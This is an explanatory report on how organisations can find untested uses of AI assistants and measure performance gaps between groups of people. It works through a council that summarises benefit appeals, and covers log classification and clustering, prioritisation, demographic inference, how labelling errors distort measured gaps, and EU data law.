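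People also use a single assistant for many different tasks. The AI developer Anthropic counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks on its chat service, Claude.ai, in late 2025, and the ten most common made up only 24% of conversations. By February 2026 their share had fallen to 19%, according to Anthropic (2026).

Workplace accounts show a similar spread. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to employers. A substantial share of the messages fitted none of the larger categories. Some tasks, such as legal and regulatory work, were common among users but made up a small part of all messages. A monitor that ranked uses by message count alone would put legal work near the bottom.

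The mix of uses can change within months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this to student holidays and many new, more casual users. Over the same three months, two automated business uses, sales outreach and financial trading, at least doubled their share of the traffic that reaches Claude through other companies' software. New features can also change the mix. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

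Some changes in use are brief. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Sampling one week every October would miss that peak.

Individual users also broaden their use over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, within six months of signing up, users double the number of distinct tasks they have tried. That count can only go up, so it is weak evidence of a change in habits. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used a better measure, which rises when a person's conversations spread more evenly over more topics and falls when they narrow. This measure rose steadily, and participants moved towards sensitive topics such as health.

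Almost every task in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in an earlier sample. This is partly because Anthropic sorts conversations into a fixed catalogue of work tasks from the US Department of Labor, so a task missing from the catalogue cannot show up as new. But it also suggests that a deployer's untested use will usually be common somewhere else. Many people use AI to summarise documents, for example, but nobody had tested what happens when a benefits office uses it to summarise appeals.

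### Asking staff

The cheapest method is a short anonymous survey. It works best with concrete questions, such as what people last pasted into the assistant and what they did with the answer. A survey can reveal uses that no log contains, including work that staff do on personal accounts. But people forget, and Chatterji and colleagues warn that self-reports are typically less detailed than usage records and subject to reporting bias. Staff may also leave out uses they suspect are forbidden.

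Many organisations also keep a register of AI uses, with a named person responsible for each. A register shows who has to act on a problem, but it contains only the uses that someone has entered. The council's register would still have listed only letter drafting months after the benefits office began using the system to summarise appeals.

### Sorting logged requests into categories

If the organisation or its supplier keeps logs, a language model can label each request with a category from a list. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, did this for M365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. Their list combined categories proposed by product managers with categories that a language model had derived from a public collection of chats. They randomly picked one user prompt from each of 175,274 conversations from one week in February 2026. Because a prompt such as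 "give me 10 more" can't be classified on its own, the classifier also received three other prompts from the same conversation. It chose a broad category first, then a narrower one in a second pass.

Requests for information and edits to existing text made up almost 60% of prompts. About 8% were ambiguous or fitted no category. The study covered only the chat window, so it left out summaries produced inside applications, such as those of email threads in Outlook. It also left out schools, universities and data that Microsoft must keep within the EU. Every published figure drew on at least five users from five different customers. This protects privacy, but a use found at only one council could not appear.

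Labels can be wrong, and some kinds are much less reliable than others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compared a model's labels with human ones using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a conversation concerned work, coursework or personal matters, but 0.55 for what the user wanted from it. Only 35% of the conversations the model labelled "expressing", where the user wants neither information nor a task done, belonged in that category.

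Errors matter most for rare uses. Let p be the true share of a use, s the share of its requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of all other requests that it wrongly puts in the same category. The share that the monitor reports is then:

reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a use makes up 1% of 10,000 requests, the classifier catches 90% of it, and f is 2%. The classifier correctly labels 90 requests and wrongly adds 198 others, so the monitor reports 2.9%, and fewer than a third of the labelled requests are real. People can estimate s and f by labelling a sample by hand, and then solve for the true share:

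p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Without that correction, a rare use can appear to grow after an update to the classifier, although nobody has changed what they do.

A bigger problem is that a classifier can find only the uses on its list. If the council's list included "letters" and "reports", the benefit appeals might well go under "letters", since they are letters. The monitor would then count an untested use as part of a tested one.

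### Grouping conversations without a list

Clustering avoids the need for a list. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. A language model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. A second model turns each topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm groups the ones that lie close together.
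3. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts browse the result, and can colour the groups by other attributes, such as language or growth.

To protect privacy, the system also discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a language model checks the remaining summaries and removes those with private information. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a council could probably afford.

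To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify broad uses such as "writing assistance", but weaker evidence that it could separate benefit appeals from other letters. The researchers treat its results as leads to investigate, and say that it cannot prove that a use is absent or show what people did with the answers.

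The privacy rules also remove the smallest uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. The council's 5,000 appeals a week would easily meet that minimum. But if an office used the assistant 40 times a month to explain letters to residents who speak one uncommon language, that use would disappear from a monthly report. This matters especially for bias monitoring, because a use that serves a small group of people tends to involve few conversations.

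Clio's privacy protections also lack a mathematical guarantee, although Anthropic found no private data in the final output when it tested them on 5,000 conversations. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a similar system at Google with differential privacy, which requires the published results to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data are included. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since applied this approach to requests for image generation and editing, because its researchers could not look at users' images. The guarantee limits bias monitoring, since results that barely depend on any one person cannot reliably reveal what only a handful of people do.

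A deployer can work around this by running the analysis twice. Anthropic drops the minimum group size when it looks for abuse, and limits the results to a few authorised staff. A council could do the same for bias. It would remove small groups from the report it circulates and keep them in a second version that only one or two people under a duty of confidentiality can open.

### Reading what fits nowhere

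Whatever the method, some requests remain unsorted, and somebody should read a random sample of them. If a use makes up a share q of the unsorted requests, the chance of meeting it at least once in a sample of n is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

A random sample of 300 uncategorized requests has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a use that makes up 1% of them. If the readers find no sign of a use in the sample, it probably makes up less than 1% of the uncategorized requests. If they find a recurring use, they add a category for it, run the classifier again and draw a new sample from the requests that are still uncategorized.

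The readers should also sample some requests from the largest tested categories, since mislabelled uses would be there. Drawing separate samples for each department helps, because a use that is rare across the council may make up half of one office's requests. Reading raw requests is the most intrusive of these methods. With benefit appeals, the readers would see medical and financial details, so the council would want to keep the sample small and remove names first.

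Longer automated jobs make all these counts less reliable. Anthropic notes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use its models, because more sessions are long tasks that the system carries out by itself. One instruction could have the system process a whole folder of residents' appeals. A monitor that counts instructions would record one use, when it should record every resident whose appeal was in the folder.

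### What a list of tasks leaves out

Many bias tests start from a list of common tasks. The best-known example, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), tested whether ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name. A language model sorted 1.1 million English prompts from paying users into subject areas. The researchers chose nine of the twenty most frequent areas, and the model then identified common tasks within them, such as writing a CV. The researchers wanted categories that were easy to understand, narrow enough to reveal a specific bias and common enough to represent typical use. They acknowledge that these aims conflict, and their final list of 66 tasks covered only about a third of prompts.

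The study also tested a random sample drawn from all prompts, including the two thirds outside the list. On these random prompts, it found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers. But the rate differed a lot between tasks, and for one older model it was above 2% when users asked for a story. One task can therefore have a problem even when the overall average is low, and the study had only an average for the prompts outside the list.

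Simple arithmetic shows how little a clean result on a partial list establishes. If the tested tasks cover a share c of all requests, the overall performance gap is:

overall gap = c × gap in tested tasks + (1 − c) × gap in untested tasks

If the tested tasks cover a third of requests (c = 1/3) and show no gap, a gap of 3 percentage points in the rest would still leave an overall gap of 2 points. Anyone who tests by task should therefore report coverage alongside the result and measure it again as uses shift, since a task list from early 2024 probably covers a different share of requests today.

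Each new task on the list adds less coverage than the one before, because the ten most common tasks account for about a fifth of Anthropic's conversations and thousands of others make up the rest. It makes more sense to choose new tasks by how badly an error could harm someone than by how often the tasks occur.

Coverage also depends on whose requests one counts. A list that covers a third of ChatGPT's traffic might cover nearly everything in a marketing department and nothing in a benefits office. Eloundou's team studied fairness towards the person typing, but in the benefits office that person is a case officer. A bad summary there disadvantages a resident, who may not know that the assistant exists.

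### Deciding which uses to deal with first

A search usually turns up more uses than anyone can test. In principle, one could multiply the number of people affected by the likely gap and the cost of an error, and rank uses by the result. The trouble is that the likely gap is what the test would measure. A rougher procedure relies on four questions that an organisation can answer beforehand:

1. How many people does the use affect, including people who never see the assistant?
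2. What happens to someone if the output is wrong?
3. Is there a reason to expect more errors for some groups?
4. Can the organisation reverse the harm, and would it notice in time?

It is best to start with the second and fourth questions. If an error could make someone lose money, housing, medical care or liberty, and the organisation could not easily put it right, the use belongs in the top tier, however few people it affects. Within each tier, uses where there is a specific reason to expect a difference between groups come first, followed by those that affect more people. Adding up points for all four questions would be simpler, but a newsletter with thousands of readers could then rank above the translation of a few dozen eviction notices.

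The third question is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to think of the differences they have already heard about. One remedy is to test one randomly chosen use from the lower tier each quarter.

Suppose the council's search finds four untested uses. Except for the appeals, the numbers are new to the example.

| Use | People affected | If the output is wrong | Reason to expect a group difference | Can the council reverse it? | Rank |
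|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of benefit appeals | 5,000 residents a week | A resident loses a payment | Letters in a second language may state the main point late or in unusual words | Partly, if someone notices | 1 |
| Translations of housing notices | 60 tenants a week | A tenant misses a deadline | Quality probably varies by language | Often not | 2 |
| Minutes of staff meetings | 400 staff a week | The minutes misreport a remark | Transcription may be worse for some accents | Yes, those present can correct them | 3 |
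| Rewording the staff newsletter | 2,000 staff a month | An awkward sentence | None known | Yes | 4 |

The translations rank well above the newsletter, which needs no test, even though they affect far fewer people. Because there are only 60 notices a week, the council can also avoid most of the problem by having a human translator check each one, which may be cheaper than designing a test.

### Test, restrict or stop

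The appeal summaries are the top priority on almost any view. Some evidence supports the worry about second-language writers. Eloundou and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as less proficient in English. That research used multiple-choice questions, so it gives reason to suspect a gap in summaries but doesn't estimate its size.

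The harm is only partly reversible, because a payment that arrives four months late does not undo an eviction. The original letter stays on file, and an officer can reopen the case. But somebody first has to notice that the summary left out the ground of appeal, and the resident has probably never seen the summary.

The council could keep using the summaries while it tests them. If the test took eight weeks and the suspicion turned out to be right, about 1,600 appeals from second-language writers would go through with no protection from bad summaries. Stopping at once would protect those residents but bring back the backlog, and people waiting for a benefit decision are often short of money. Nobody knows whether tired officers skimming long letters were fairer, either.

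The best choice is to restrict the use immediately while testing it. An omission does little damage if the officer grants the appeal anyway, so the council could let officers grant appeals based on the summary, but require a colleague who has not seen the summary to read the full letter before any refusal. If officers would refuse half of the 5,000 appeals, reading those letters at ten minutes each would take about 420 hours a week, which is half the time needed to read everything but still the work of around eleven people.

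The restriction also produces test data. The second reader writes down the ground of appeal, and the council checks whether the summary contained it. Refusals alone would overstate how often summaries omit the ground, because an omission makes refusal more likely. The second readers should therefore also read a random sample of the appeals that officers intend to grant.

If the council cannot find the staff for this, it should stop using the summaries for appeals until it can. Before seeing any results, it should also decide how large a gap would make it stop, because almost any gap will look tolerable once the office relies on the time saved.

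### Whether the provider or the deployer should look

The council has done all the work in this example, and people disagree about whether its supplier should share it. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, start from the view that fairness depends on the setting, which the provider of a general-purpose model often cannot foresee. For example, a provider that trains a model never to produce racist language may make it useless for finding racist clauses in old property deeds. They would therefore ask both providers and the organisations using their models to gather and share information, rather than require providers to achieve particular outcomes.

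Under the proposal, providers would study how their training choices affect later differences between groups. A provider without the money for this would disclose enough for outside researchers to do it. Providers would also disclose which deployers use their models and in which fields, so that an auditor who finds discrimination in one product can trace its source.

Deployers would disclose which social groups their users belong to, what people use the system for, and how it stores and uses personal history. They would also evaluate the system before and after release, with both real and artificial data, and with outsiders as well as their own staff. Not all of this would be public. Demographic data, for instance, could go only to auditors and government agencies.

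This proposal is a reasonable starting point, but it is an argument about who should do what, and nobody has tried it at scale. Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure does not guarantee that anyone acts on a problem, and that US federal agencies have struggled with the inventories of AI uses that a 2020 executive order requires. The proposal also relies on deployers reporting uses that many of them have not yet discovered.

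There is a strong case for having providers do the monitoring instead, because only they see enough traffic. If 200 councils each summarised 50 appeals a week, none would have enough cases to find a gap for a small group, but their common supplier would see 10,000. Raman's team also points out that when many organisations rely on one model, the same flaw can affect both a person's job application and their housing application. No single deployer could observe this, because each sees only its own cases.

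But providers see less of how their systems are used than their totals suggest. Anthropic's original Clio study left out business customers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), its regularly updated figures on ChatGPT use, leaves out enterprise accounts and so probably understates business use. The Microsoft study would probably have missed an EU council's requests too. A provider that had access to every request could see that a summary had omitted a paragraph, but it still would not know that the paragraph contained the only valid ground of appeal or that the officer never opened the letter.

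Only deployers know the context needed to judge what an error means, so others would leave monitoring to them. But deployers know less about how their own staff use AI than this proposal assumes. In the EU part of the public sector survey, more than three times as many people had used generative AI as said their employer had adopted any AI. Small deployers may also have too few cases and too little expertise to run a test.

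Neither the provider nor the deployer can do this job alone. The provider can group each customer's requests at low cost and give the customer the result, including the small groups that a public report would hide. It can also run large shared tests of uses that several customers have in common. This goes further than the disclosures Raman's team asks of providers, and customers would probably have to write it into their contracts. The deployer has to say what counts as a serious error, rank the uses and decide which to stop. In the council's case, the supplier might report that one department sends thousands of long letters a week for summary, and anyone in the benefits office could then say what those letters are.

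## Deciding which groups to compare and how to identify them

To measure a performance gap in its appeal summaries, the council has to choose which groups of residents to compare and then work out which appeals came from each group. In the usual monitoring loop, the records already show each person's group, but a benefit appeal arrives as a letter with a name, an address and a reference number.

### Choosing groups for a new use

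Discrimination law provides a starting list. EU equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights adds language, among other grounds. These are effectively the minimum for a public body to check. But legislators had human decisions in mind, so the list is a poor guide to where a language model will do badly. To predict that, it helps to look at how the model's input differs from one person to another.

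Language is a strong candidate for comparison. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, turned real Chinese requests for writing help into English at controlled levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open-weight models. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but poorly organised requests got poorly organised answers, which fits the council's worry about letters that put the main point late. The effect of each point is small, although a weak writer will often score low on several aspects. The study supports choosing this group, but it doesn't estimate the council's gap because it tested typed requests, not documents to be summarised.

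Dialect needs separate treatment because dialect speakers may be fluent. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, scored 7.4 percentage points lower on a broad exam-style test when the questions were in African American English. That figure covers only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, so its score could only fall. The net loss across all questions may be smaller.

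Age can affect how people phrase requests. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 smartphone requests from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. About a fifth were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", and AI agents did substantially worse on the full set than on ordinary benchmark instructions. But researchers write benchmark instructions to be clear, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between natural speech and test material rather than age. Requests in younger people's own words would be a better comparison.

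For disability, what a request is about can matter more than how it is written. *AccessEval* (2025) compares answers to the same query with and without a disability context. In one case, a model suggested hearing aids when asked about help for a person with a visual impairment.

A system can also serve women and older people adequately on average but fail older women. Checking every combination is rarely practical. If the council split its 200 weekly appeals from second-language writers by sex and three age bands, it would have about 33 in each group, and comparing groups that small produces both false alarms and missed gaps.

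Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how unstable results for combined groups can be, using predictions from US census surveys. When a correction narrowed a gap by race or by sex, at least one combination of race and sex fared worse in 70% of cases, but rerunning the uncorrected model with a different random seed and sample gave the same pattern 55% of the time. In 58% of reruns, a different combination came out worst. An organisation that names its worst-served combination after one run may therefore be reporting little more than chance. It is safer to choose a few combinations beforehand and state the reason for each.

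### Searching for groups nobody listed

A monitor can also start from the failures and look for what they have in common. *BehaviorBox* (2025) calls this slice finding, which means automatically searching for sets of inputs on which a model does worse than usual.

One approach is to cluster the texts by both meaning and output, as *AIA²* (2026) does for classifiers. Meaning alone groups similar letters whether or not the system handled them well, and output alone mixes unrelated letters. For summaries, the council could combine each letter's meaning with the second reader's verdict on whether the ground of appeal was missing. People still have to check whether the failures in a cluster belong together. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced that work by having an algorithm pick the most uncertain cases for a person to check. On some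 groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, this needed only 2% to 10% of the labels.

The trouble is that anyone who searches through enough patterns will find a striking one. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check. The auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties in advance, such as "the letter is longer than two pages", and compares error rates with and without each property. A computer then shuffles the yes/no labels at random to make decoys, which show how large a difference chance can produce. For any cutoff, the estimated share of false findings is:

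(L / K) × D / R

Here L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of real properties and decoys that pass the cutoff. If two of 200 decoys and five of 40 real properties pass, the estimate is 8%. The auditor then uses examples that were set aside to retest the real properties that passed.

In a test where questions that needed a long chain of lookups were made harder, the method easily found the difficulty. The model failed 65% of those questions and 7.5% of the others. On samples of 115 to 160 questions from two public benchmarks, the method confirmed no differences. In simulations with the same sample sizes, it confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, so finding nothing in samples this small does not rule out a difference of that size.

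A confirmed pattern defines a group of letters, but not the group of people who write them. If summaries fail on letters with the request in the last paragraph, the council still has to find out who writes such letters, though it can start fixing the problem before it knows.

### Asking people and linking records

Self-report is the best source for anything that depends on identity, such as ethnicity or gender. Its main error comes from people who don't answer. Suppose summaries omit the ground of appeal for 10% of second-language writers and 5% of other residents. If half of the second-language writers answer a question about language, and those who answer are more confident writers with an omission rate of 6%, the gap appears to be 1 percentage point instead of 5. People who answer know they are disclosing personal information, and may fear that it will affect their claim. With a good response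 rate, self-report can support a direct estimate of the gap, and even a modest sample can help check other methods.

Linking to records the council already holds avoids asking residents a new question. Its benefit files contain dates of birth and may show disability payments or requests for an interpreter. Such records are usually reliable for age, but a list of people who receive disability payments misses disabled people who never claimed. Linking also uses information for a purpose that residents may not expect, and the combined file reveals more about them than either file alone. A data intermediary, a trusted third party that links the records and returns only the results, can limit these problems. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) recommends considering an intermediary before relying on inferred race.

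### Inferring groups from names and addresses

US regulators and companies often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live. For surname s, area g and racial group r, the estimated probability is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum runs over all groups r′. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r's whole population that lives in the area. Suppose 60% of people with a surname belong to group a and 40% to group b, and that 1% of group a and 3% of group b live in the area. The probability of group a is then 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.012), or one third, so group b is now more likely, although the surname alone favoured group a. In an example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the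 U.S* (2024), which describes LinkedIn's version, a person named Diaz in one Californian postcode has an 81% probability of being Hispanic.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives live near one another. The population tables also contain errors. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the US census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

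Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. It identified race correctly for 81% of them, but its error rate varied across groups. The second column below is calculated from their counts.

| Group | Share of people given this label who belong to the group | Share of the group that gets this label |
|---|---|---|
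| White | 86% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 79% |
| Black | 74% | 65% |
| Asian | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 20% | 13% |

The formula labeled nearly a third of Black voters "White". Such labels can support rough comparisons between large groups, but not decisions about individuals. The formula also needs racial statistics that many European countries, including France, do not collect. Surnames are also weak evidence of a person's first language.

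The privacy problem is that people are given a racial label without knowing it. With gender, the label itself can do harm. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that guessing gender from a name or face overrides people's right to define it themselves, which particularly harms transgender and nonbinary people. They accept that such guesses can give a valid measure of how women fare compared with men, but would allow guessing only to find discrimination, and only where no other reasonable method exists. This seems right, but a monitor that relies on these guesses cannot measure how transgender and nonbinary people fare.

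### Reading signals in the text, or adding them

A language model can also guess a writer's group from the text. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested this on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing messages in which people described themselves. On a score where 1 is perfect, the model reached 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. But it labeled half of the women as men and correctly identified none of the users aged 45 or over. It tended to label people who wrote about technical topics as men. If a system also answers technical questions better than other questions, monitoring that uses these labels will show a gap between men and women that is partly a gap between topics.

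Guessing a writer's group from their text poses a high privacy risk even when the guesses are poor, because the same text reveals so much else about the writer. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine personal attributes from each artificial conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Before using such a labeller, an organisation should test it on neutral questions that contain no evidence about the writer, as *DAIQ* (2025) does, and count how often it names a group instead of declining.

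Text signals work best when the concern is a feature of the text itself. For example, a reader can judge whether a letter puts its main point late without guessing where the writer was born.

The tester can instead add the signal, for instance by changing only the name in a paired test or, like Zhou and colleagues, by rewriting a request at several levels of fluency. The tester then knows the label and needs little or no personal data. The change may still alter more than intended. Human raters gave Zhou's translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. Added signals can support a claim that the system reacts to a name or a style, but they cannot establish how large the gap is among real residents, whose letters differ in many ways at once.

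### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

If labelling errors are unrelated to how well the system works, they shrink the gap by a predictable amount:

measured gap = (1 − w_a − w_b) × true gap

Here w_a is the share of people with label a who belong to group b, and w_b is the share of people with label b who belong to group a. In the earlier example, the true omission rates were 10% and 5%. If 20% of the people with each label are mislabeled, the measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9% for people with the second-language label and 6% for the others, so the true gap of 5 points is measured as 3.

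The shrinkage can be much worse for a small group. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of the council's second-language letters and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It classifies about 95% of all letters correctly. But each week it flags 180 of the 200 second-language letters and 240 of the other 4,800, so most of the flagged letters are mistakes, and the measured gap falls to 2.1 points. If the council knows the error rates from a hand-checked sample, it can divide the measured gap by the shrinkage factor to recover the true gap, though this also magnifies random error.

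The correction fails when the labelling errors are related to the outcome. The next table uses 1,000 letters from each group, with 100 omissions among second-language writers and 50 among the others. In every row, 20% of the letters given each label are mislabelled.

| Which letters get the wrong label | Omissions per 1,000 letters labelled second-language | Omissions per 1,000 letters labelled first-language | Measured gap |
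|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 90 | 60 | 3 points |
| Confusing letters by native speakers, and clear ones by second-language writers | 135 | 15 | 12 points |
| Letters by second-language writers who never asked for help, and random ones by native speakers | 50 | 100 | −5 points |

The second row could come from a classifier that mistakes muddled writing for second-language writing, since muddled letters are also harder to summarise. The third could come from using interpreter requests as labels, if people who ask for an interpreter also get help with their letters. The labels are equally accurate in all three rows, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge the result.

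Xin and colleagues showed this in real data by matching the North Carolina voters with average car insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the difference to $1.71, but with inferred race it rose to $3.42. This is probably because the formula for inferring race and the insurance price both depend on address. White people in mostly Black areas, where premiums are higher, are more likely to be labelled Black. The distortion would probably be smaller with individual quotes, because the prices used here varied only by postcode, age and sex.

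### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Age, sex and language are not on the list, so an organisation can use them under the ordinary rules, with a lawful basis and no more data than it needs. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the special rules also cover data that reveal sexual orientation indirectly, so guessing ethnicity from a surname very probably falls under them. A first language can also point to ethnic origin, so a cautious council would treat it as sensitive.

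The AI Act's exception allowing the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. It has also covered deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models since the Act's amendments entered into force, on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. In the amending law, the European Union justified this by describing bias detection as a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits the use of sensitive data.

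The use must be "strictly necessary". Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, the organisation must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
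4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Several of these conditions make monitoring harder. The first would require the council to explain why a test with artificial letters is not enough. It can reasonably answer that such a test cannot measure the gap among real residents. The fourth would stop the council from sending letters with ethnic labels to its supplier, and could rule out using a data intermediary unless the law treats the intermediary as part of the council's own processing. The fifth makes it hard to keep labelled cases as a baseline for the next model update, but the council could keep anonymous totals for each group if the groups are large enough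 that nobody can identify a person in them.

The EU's data protection authorities wanted the wider exception to have a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review's summary of their joint opinion. The final text kept the strict necessity test. The digital rights network EDRi still objects, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the rules on sensitive data among the safeguards that the amendments weaken or complicate.

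### Estimating a gap without labels

There are mathematical limits to measuring bias without sensitive data. Suppose the council knows, perhaps from an old survey, that 200 of its 5,000 weekly appeals come from second-language writers, but not which ones. It finds 260 omissions, which could affect all 200 of those appeals or none of them. The gap in omission rates between second-language writers and everyone else could therefore be anywhere from −5 to +99 percentage points, and more appeals with the same proportions would not narrow the range.

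Partial information about who belongs to a group can still narrow the estimate of that group's error rate. Suppose 90 of 100 appeals from one housing estate come from second-language writers, and 20 of the 100 summaries have omissions. At most ten of those 20 can be summaries of other residents' appeals, so between 10 and 20 of the 90 summaries for second-language writers have omissions, a rate of 11% to 22%. Xin and colleagues report a general result by Kallus, Mao and Zhou that when group membership is known only through proxies, the data usually determine only a range for the gap between groups.

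Methods that return a single value have to add an assumption. The standard method weights each person by their estimated probability of belonging to a group. According to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), this implicitly assumes that race makes no difference to outcomes among people with the same surname, area and other recorded characteristics, yet such differences are much of what an audit is meant to detect. The paper's alternative assumes that surname makes no difference to outcomes once race, area and the other characteristics are accounted for. This may be reasonable for a tax audit, but it is doubtful for a language model that reads the name at the bottom of a letter and may react to it.

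A proxy can also be more useful for some comparisons than for others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) describes a trial on census data in which the researchers hid people's race and used a proxy to estimate income differences. For the comparison on which the proxy was most informative, the estimate was 0.034 and the true figure was 0.028. The proxy was much less informative about the other comparisons, so those estimates need more caution.

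Other methods learn groups from the data and try to protect those groups. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), the guarantee for real groups depends on how closely the learned groups match them. Checking this requires some labels for the real groups.

A group's highest possible error rate can be calculated without identifying its members. It is the overall error rate divided by the group's share of cases. If the council cut omissions to 0.2% of all summaries, second-language writers, who write 4% of appeals, could have an omission rate of at most 5%. Reducing overall errors this far would protect every group of that size, including ones nobody thought of, but it requires a very accurate system.

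### Whether to collect the data

The strongest reason to collect group data is that the alternatives are weak. US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acted against Ally Bank over its car loans in 2013, it had to infer borrowers' race. Critics attacked the method, and the dispute became partly about the inferred labels. The people who would be harmed most by an undetected gap between groups may also want someone to look for it. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns that biased AI can harm disabled people.

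However, a file of residents' ethnicity or health data can leak, and a later administration could use it for something else. Some people may stop claiming benefits if the form asks for too much personal information. Measuring a gap also does not guarantee that it can be fixed. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* notes that having data on ethnicity does not always make it possible to build a non-discriminatory system.

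These objections apply more strongly to collecting everything about everyone than to collecting a small sample for a fixed purpose. The case for a sample is stronger when an error can cause someone to lose a benefit payment and the organisation is prepared to act on the result. If the organisation has no plan to act, it should not collect the data.

The council could send an optional question about first language to a random sample of people who appeal, on a separate sheet that case officers never see. One or two authorised staff would match the replies to the second readers' findings by reference number. The second readers would also note whether each letter puts its main point late, including letters from people who don't reply. If late main points are much more common among those who don't reply, the gap measured from the replies is probably too small.

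## Measuring gaps in free-form answers

A hospital learns within 30 days whether its model correctly predicted a readmission. A council that uses a model to summarise benefit appeals has no such check, because there is no single correct summary to compare with. The appeal's outcome doesn't show whether the summary was good either, since the officer's decision depends partly on the summary.

The usual way round this is to replace "Is the answer right?" with narrower questions that a reader can answer yes or no. For an appeal summary, the council might ask:

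1. Does it state the resident's ground of appeal?
2. Are the dates and amounts correct?
3. Does it mention the evidence that the resident enclosed?
4. Is everything in the summary also in the letter?

The council then computes each group's failure rate on each question. The performance gap for a question is the difference between the two groups' rates. The council should not combine the questions into one score, because a summary that leaves out the ground of appeal but passes the other three questions would score 75%, although it is nearly useless to the officer.

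Some qualities, such as how encouraging a piece of career advice is, can't be scored yes or no. A reader can instead compare two answers and judge which is more encouraging. People can check a few hundred answers by hand. Beyond that, most organisations need a grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, and the grader makes errors of its own.

### Three sources of evidence

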